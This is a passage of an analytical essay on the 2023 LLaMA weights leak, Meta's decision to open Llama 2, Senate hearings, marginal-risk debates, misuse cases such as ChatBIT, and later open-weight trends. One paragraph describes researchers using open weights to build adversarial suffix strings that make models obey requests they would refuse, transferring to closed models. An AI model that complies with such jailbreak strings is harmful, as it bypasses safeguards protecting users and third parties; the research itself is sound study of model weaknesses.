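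The objection about revenue was weaker for Meta than it would have been for OpenAI, because Meta makes its money from advertising. In a July 2024 blog post, Zuckerberg argued that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's business as it would that of a company selling access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology, after Meta had spent years under the rules of Apple's and Google's app stores. Both reasons would have applied even if LLaMA had never leaked.

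### How far did the leak move Meta?

The case for openness inside Meta predated the leak. When Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013, LeCun's first question was whether the company would publish its work as open source. His Paris team had wanted the first LLaMA to be open source too.

The leak could have changed the strength of each side's case. It let people outside research try the model, and some of them then told Meta's leaders how much they wanted it. It also discredited the compromise of gated release. After a failure that Nick Clegg likened to Swiss cheese, anyone proposing another gated release would have had to explain why that one wouldn't leak. But the leak also brought Meta a hostile letter from two senators, the sort of attention its lawyers had predicted.

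Meta would have seen some of the demand anyway from requests through its own form, though the leak's publicity may have prompted some of those. The weekly calls are not strong evidence either, because Zuckerberg had set up weekly executive meetings on AI in January 2023, before LLaMA's release.

LeCun, who had been on the winning side, is the main source for the claim that the leak led to the requests and the requests led to the debate. He told Goldman this in 2024, when Llama was a success. In the Paris talk, after he had left Meta and while the company was turning away from openness, he described the debate again without mentioning the leak. He said only that the first LLaMA had not really been open. None of the executives who argued against release has given a comparable account under their own name. The leak probably made it easier for Zuckerberg to side with people he already trusted,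 but he probably would not have kept Llama 2 closed without it.

### What Llama 2 allowed

On 18 July 2023, Meta made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*). It came in 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter sizes, each with a base version and a version fine-tuned for chat. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta, a rule meant mainly for its largest competitors. An acceptable use policy also prohibited some applications, which is one reason the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the usual definition of open source, disputed Meta's use of the term.

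People who wanted the Llama 2 files from Meta still had to fill in a form, but its main purpose was now to get them to accept the licence, not to select researchers. Because the licence let them pass copies on, a leak would have been nearly meaningless.

The release only partly addressed the senators' questions. Meta published much more about safety than it had in February. Its Llama 2 paper described how more than 350 people had tried to provoke harmful answers and how Meta had trained the chat models to refuse dangerous requests. But the base models, which had no such training, were available through the same form, so anyone who wanted to avoid the refusals could start from those.

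Meta also held back a fourth model, with 34 billion parameters, until it met safety targets, according to Wikipedia's *Llama (language model)*. This is the closest match to the release threshold in question 6. The threshold was evidently not based on size, since Meta released the larger 70-billion-parameter model on time.

Meta did the opposite of what the senators had hinted at on vetting and hosted access. It stopped choosing its users, and its acceptable use policy gave it no way to see what they did with the model.

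Outsiders also learned less about the training data. Meta had listed the sources for the first LLaMA, but for Llama 2 it said only that the data was publicly available and included nothing from its own products. Goldman nevertheless counts Facebook and Instagram material among the data Meta did not disclose. The senators had asked about this in question 8, and nobody outside Meta can settle it without a list of sources.

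### The hearing and the framework

On 25 July, a week after the release, Blumenthal brought up both models near the end of a hearing (official record in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He acknowledged that Llama 2 came with more safety documentation but suspected that business interests were driving Meta's decisions.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, replied that releasing a dangerous model lets any bad actor use it, including those with little expertise or computing power. Bengio, a long-standing supporter of open source, wanted the government to define which systems are dangerous and ensure that developers evaluate them before release. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was more concerned with liability. He argued that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer built a bomb, a warning on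 the packet would not excuse the company, and by that reasoning neither would an acceptable use policy excuse Meta.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considered the risks of the open models released so far "relatively limited". He worried about models two or three years away that might help people make biological weapons. Like the senators, he pointed out that a developer keeps control only of a model it hosts. Anthropic sells hosted access, so Amodei had a commercial reason to prefer it. This makes his concession about existing models more credible, and the concession weakens the senators' claim that LLaMA was already a serious danger. Nobody from Meta testified that day.

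In September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page outline for a law. It would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to get a licence from an independent body. To get one, they would have to test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The outline did not mention open models or leaks. LLaMA was well below GPT-4's level, so Meta might not have needed a licence for it.

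They also called for export controls to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. A developer probably could not obey such a rule while letting anyone download its weights, but the senators did not address this conflict. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. Congress never enacted the licensing scheme.

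## Was the leak a turning point?

In March 2023, people who thought the leak would change the field usually compared it to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had released for free the previous August. Until then, the best-known image generators, such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, ran only on their makers' servers. Stable Diffusion let hobbyists run a model at home and change how it worked. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, argued the day after llama.cpp came out that the same thing was happening to language models. Willison had expected to wait a few more years before running a GPT-3-class model at home. In The Guardian's *Will Meta’s massive leak democratise AI* (2023), Alex Hern argued in economic terms that a company can act as gatekeeper only until somebody, willingly or not, makes something almost as good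 available for free.

In May 2023, Schneier and Waldo argued in *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter* that governments could no longer control the technology by regulating a few large companies, because too many people in too many countries were now modifying models. In their view, governments could only regulate how people used the models or offer incentives.

That autumn, a retrospective in VentureBeat (2023) proposed Llama, ahead of ChatGPT, as the AI story of the year. It credited the leak with giving developers around the world full access to a GPT-level model for the first time. But several of the executives it quoted were praising Llama 2, which one called the first truly capable open model. Another singled out its commercial licence.

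Calling the leak a "turning point" could mean that it spread capable models more widely, caused a wave of misuse, or ended gated release. Each claim needs different evidence, and some are better supported than others.

### Did it spread capable models further?

Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI lab, thought language models would have progressed and spread much the same if Meta had never released LLaMA. In June 2023 he pointed out to VentureBeat that a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had just published a better model, Falcon-40B. Manning was talking about the whole release, so his argument applies even more strongly to the leak, which only gave more people access to the model.

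The institute's own description of Falcon-40B supports him. It dates the start of training to December 2022, two months before Meta announced LLaMA, so Falcon was not a response to LLaMA. (The decision to give it away might have been.)

The timing is also the best argument against Manning. Falcon came out about 12 weeks after the torrent, and by then people had built llama.cpp, Alpaca and Vicuna. Manning said that LLaMA was larger and better than anything the volunteer collectives had released, so for most of that spring, people without Meta's approval had no equally good substitute for LLaMA. Falcon-40B was also less convenient to run at home. At four bits per weight it takes about 20 gigabytes, five times as much as LLaMA-7B, although the institute released a smaller Falcon too.

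The tools built for LLaMA outlasted the model, and llama.cpp now runs models from many developers. Georgi Gerganov, who wrote it, had already written a similar program, whisper.cpp, for OpenAI's speech-recognition model, so he would probably have found some language model to work on without the leak. It is less certain that so many people would have been eager to help him.

Some accounts exaggerate how much people built on the weights. Schneier and Waldo listed five new open models (Alpaca, Cerebras-GPT, Dolly, HuggingChat and StableLM) and wrote that most used LLaMA, but only Alpaca and HuggingChat did. The VentureBeat retrospective repeated Meta's count of more than 7,000 Llama derivatives, which included those of Llama 2, and gave Dolly and RedPajama as examples. But Databricks made Dolly from older open models, and Together trained the RedPajama models from scratch.

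Willison predicted that LLaMA would remain mostly a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed the licence. Meta did so with Llama 2, four and a half months after the leak, and businesses could then build on it legally. The leak had a smaller effect than the retrospectives suggest. It let people start experimenting at home about three months earlier, and it probably made the tools better and more popular by July than they would otherwise have been.

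### Did the predicted harm arrive?

The Verge reported that after the leak, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish tweeted, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, were sceptical. In AI as Normal Technology's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they wrote that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been available for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They did know of many people misusing models to save time or make money, such as students cheating on homework. That sort of misuse doesn't require an open model, because a cheating student's request to a hosted model looks the same as any other request for an essay.

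Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that writing lies already cost little, so lowering the cost further would not help propagandists much. Similarly, they said, spammers found it harder to find gullible people than to write emails. They based this on a paper's argument that Nigerian scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, to filter out sceptics. They stopped relying on the paper after Jenna Burrell, drawing on years of on-the-ground research, objected that its thought experiments did not match how people in Nigeria use the internet. They thought the greater danger was personalised conversation, which can persuade people better than a single message.

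Kapoor and Narayanan suggested that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months. No wave of attacks traced to LLaMA followed. In July 2023, the security firm SlashNext reported that WormGPT, the first criminal chatbot to become notorious, was apparently based on GPT-J. That fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that criminals already had usable models.

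One weakness of the test is that nobody has logs from a model on a criminal's laptop, whereas a company that hosts a model can search its logs for fraud. When a colleague asked about this, Kapoor and Narayanan answered that software could detect machine-written text fairly well in bulk. But outsiders rarely see phishing emails in bulk, and even a reliable detector would not identify the model that wrote them. The lack of reports is good evidence against a large, conspicuous increase but weaker evidence against a modest one.

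In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) describes attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to hosted ones. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

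This looks more like what Ladish feared, but it came more than three and a half years later, after many developers had deliberately published much stronger models. It therefore provides almost no evidence about the effects of the LLaMA leak. It counts against hosted access as well as open weights, since some of the attackers bought access to hosted models.

### Marginal risk

To blame a release for harm, it is not enough to find criminals using the model. They might have done the same thing with another tool. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed measuring marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. An analyst should:

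1. specify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have
2. estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models
3. describe the existing defences
4. look for evidence that open models add to the harm
5. consider how easily defenders could adapt
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions

The third step matters a lot for phishing because an email filter may catch a scam whether a person or a model wrote it. A model's ability to write convincing scams therefore does not prove that more scams will succeed. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The phishing study, for instance, specified the threat clearly but did not show that scams written with open models would get past the protections in email services and operating systems.

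The method does not always favor open models. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, at least in early 2024, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone could fine-tune an open image generator on a particular person and share the resulting model with people who lacked the skill to make one. Co-author Joelle Pineau was a Meta executive who had argued for opening Llama 2, and other co-authors worked for companies that distribute open models, so the finding about images, at least, runs against their interests.

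Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, made the opposing case. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far, but argued that some models likely to be developed soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Publishing ordinary open-source software tends to help defenders because they can quickly write and distribute a patch. Flaws in a model are harder to fix, and a user who wants the dangerous behaviour has no reason to install the fix.

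Researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and Vicuna-7B, a descendant of LLaMA, to construct strings of characters that could be added to a request to make a model obey it when it would otherwise refuse. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, so the researchers had used open models to find weaknesses in closed ones. However, the researchers who published the method were academics, and Vicuna would probably have existed without the leak.

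The two papers disagree more about the burden of proof than about LLaMA. Kapoor and colleagues wanted evidence of added harm before anyone concluded that open models were dangerous. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess the danger before release, because evidence that arrives afterwards is too late to act on. The first approach is sensible for LLaMA, since the model was weak and similar ones were on the way, but it is riskier for a model well ahead of everything else in circulation. Under this approach, every new release can also pass if each is only slightly more dangerous than the last, even though the increases add up to a great deal.

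According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools, and even a good comparison at release cannot show what later fine-tuning will make possible.

The US government mostly sided with the advocates of open models. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on models with widely available weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, produced. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024) also used marginal risk as its standard, and recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights for the time being. The NTIA did not adopt the view of the senators who wrote to Meta about LLaMA, who had treated open release as something a company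 should have to justify.

### ChatBIT

The most specific case of misuse that might involve the first LLaMA is a Chinese military project. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had fine-tuned a 13B Llama model on 100,000 military dialogues. The researchers called the model ChatBIT and intended it for intelligence work and answering military questions.

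The Chinese researchers probably used the first LLaMA, but the sources conflict. Pomfret and Pang's story has "Llama 2 13B", released in February 2023, but Llama 2 did not exist until July. Dawn's copy of the story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), has "an earlier Llama 2 13B", while Pakistan Today's has "an earlier Llama 13B", which looks like a correction. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), which is based on the Chinese papers, also mentions Llama 2, but gives the model one trillion training tokens and cites Meta's paper of February 2023. Both details fit the first LLaMA-13B; Llama 2 had two trillion tokens. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) nevertheless names Llama 2.

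Even if ChatBIT did start from the first LLaMA, nobody has shown where its makers got the weights. The leak is a plausible source, but it hardly mattered by 2024 because anyone could download Llama 2, as other Chinese defence researchers did. Cheung describes a simulation at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, in which Llama 2 helped choose settings for jamming enemy radar and raised the system's reward score by roughly 25 to 31 per cent.

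ChatBIT's abilities are also uncertain. Pomfret and Pang reported that it beat models "roughly 90% as capable" as "ChatGPT-4". This seems to be a garbled version of LMSYS's claim about Vicuna, the model that ChatBIT's makers used for comparison. LMSYS had claimed 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, not GPT-4's. Pineau dismissed ChatBIT's 100,000 dialogues as "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens in most training sets, but that compares fine-tuning with the original training. Vicuna was fine-tuned on only about 70,000 conversations, and a small, specialised set of examples can improve a model at a narrow task. ChatBIT may well have answered military questions better than Vicuna, though Vicuna was a low standard to beat. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

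### Did gated release end?

Meta stopped screening users of its main language models after the leak, and researchers took the episode as evidence that such screening does not work. Kapoor and colleagues cited LLaMA when they explained why weights offered to a restricted group may effectively be public. Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent, since the files are small enough to share untraceably, but they still suggested gated downloads as one way to give outside auditors access. By their reasoning, a developer should offer gated downloads only for models it could tolerate being made public. For other models, they suggested a research interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

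At least one other model leaked after LLaMA. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said the leaked copy was watermarked. Meta's LLaMA files were identical across recipients and apparently had no watermark.

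Gated downloads continued, however. Since November 2024, Google DeepMind has offered the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, to academics who apply and agree not to use them commercially. Meta chose a similar arrangement for LLaMA. Also in November 2024, researchers at MIT weakened the effect of DeepMind's restrictions without a leak by releasing Boltz-1, a freely licensed model of similar accuracy.

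The LLaMA leak did not test gated hosted access, in which approved users can use a model but never receive its weights. OpenAI had used this arrangement for GPT-3, admitting customers from a waiting list. In April 2026 Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, on the grounds that the model had become much better at hacking. Its Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software, as Epoch AI recounted in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Approved users could misuse their access or share an account, but they could not leak the weights.

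The strictest period lasted only two months. It ended on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Two months may still be useful if defenders repair their software in that time, and it is much longer than the week or so that Meta's restrictions on LLaMA lasted.

### Open weights after Llama

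In late 2024 Nathan Lambert of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI estimated to Goldman that more than 90 per cent of the open models in use were based on Llama. Meta's lead did not last. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 but never released Behemoth, the largest version it had announced. In April 2026 it replaced Llama in its own chatbots with a new model, Muse Spark, and did not publish the weights. Pineau had warned in the VentureBeat retrospective that Meta was "not committing to releasing everything" and would decide case by case. If the leak did help push Meta towards openness, the effect lasted no more than about three years.

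Chinese companies took the lead in open models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reported that Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. That month, 63 per cent of new derivatives uploaded there were based on Chinese models. These figures count uploads and downloads, not people, so they can't be compared directly with Lambert's estimate of use, but the change is too large to be a result of the counting method.

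The leak contributed only a little to this. Alibaba's researchers wrote in their first Qwen technical report, in 2023, that they had adapted LLaMA's design, but they could have got that design from Meta's published paper and code without the leaked weights.

In July 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz charted the best open and closed models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes that LMSYS started after Vicuna. Closed models led by a very large margin in 2023. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the two groups were about even for nearly a year. Closed models pulled ahead again in 2026, and the best open-weight models are now some months behind.

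The largest released models are also now too big for home computers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, about 43 times as much as the largest LLaMA at the same precision. NTIA had pointed out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, and that this affects how well takedown requests work. It is much easier to send a legal notice to a data-centre company than to thousands of laptop owners. Smaller models remain as hard to control as LLaMA was. Willison, whose notes in *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* helped people use the leaked files, was running a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 on a laptop in November 2026.

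Schneier and Waldo were right that no government could recall the models already in circulation, but less right about new ones. Thousands of people can fine-tune a model, but few organisations can afford to train a leading one, and a government can still regulate those organisations. China is preparing to do so, and on 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites or programming interfaces. Open-source exports would go through simplified licensing, which could give Beijing some say over future releases from the companies that now lead in open weights. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt.
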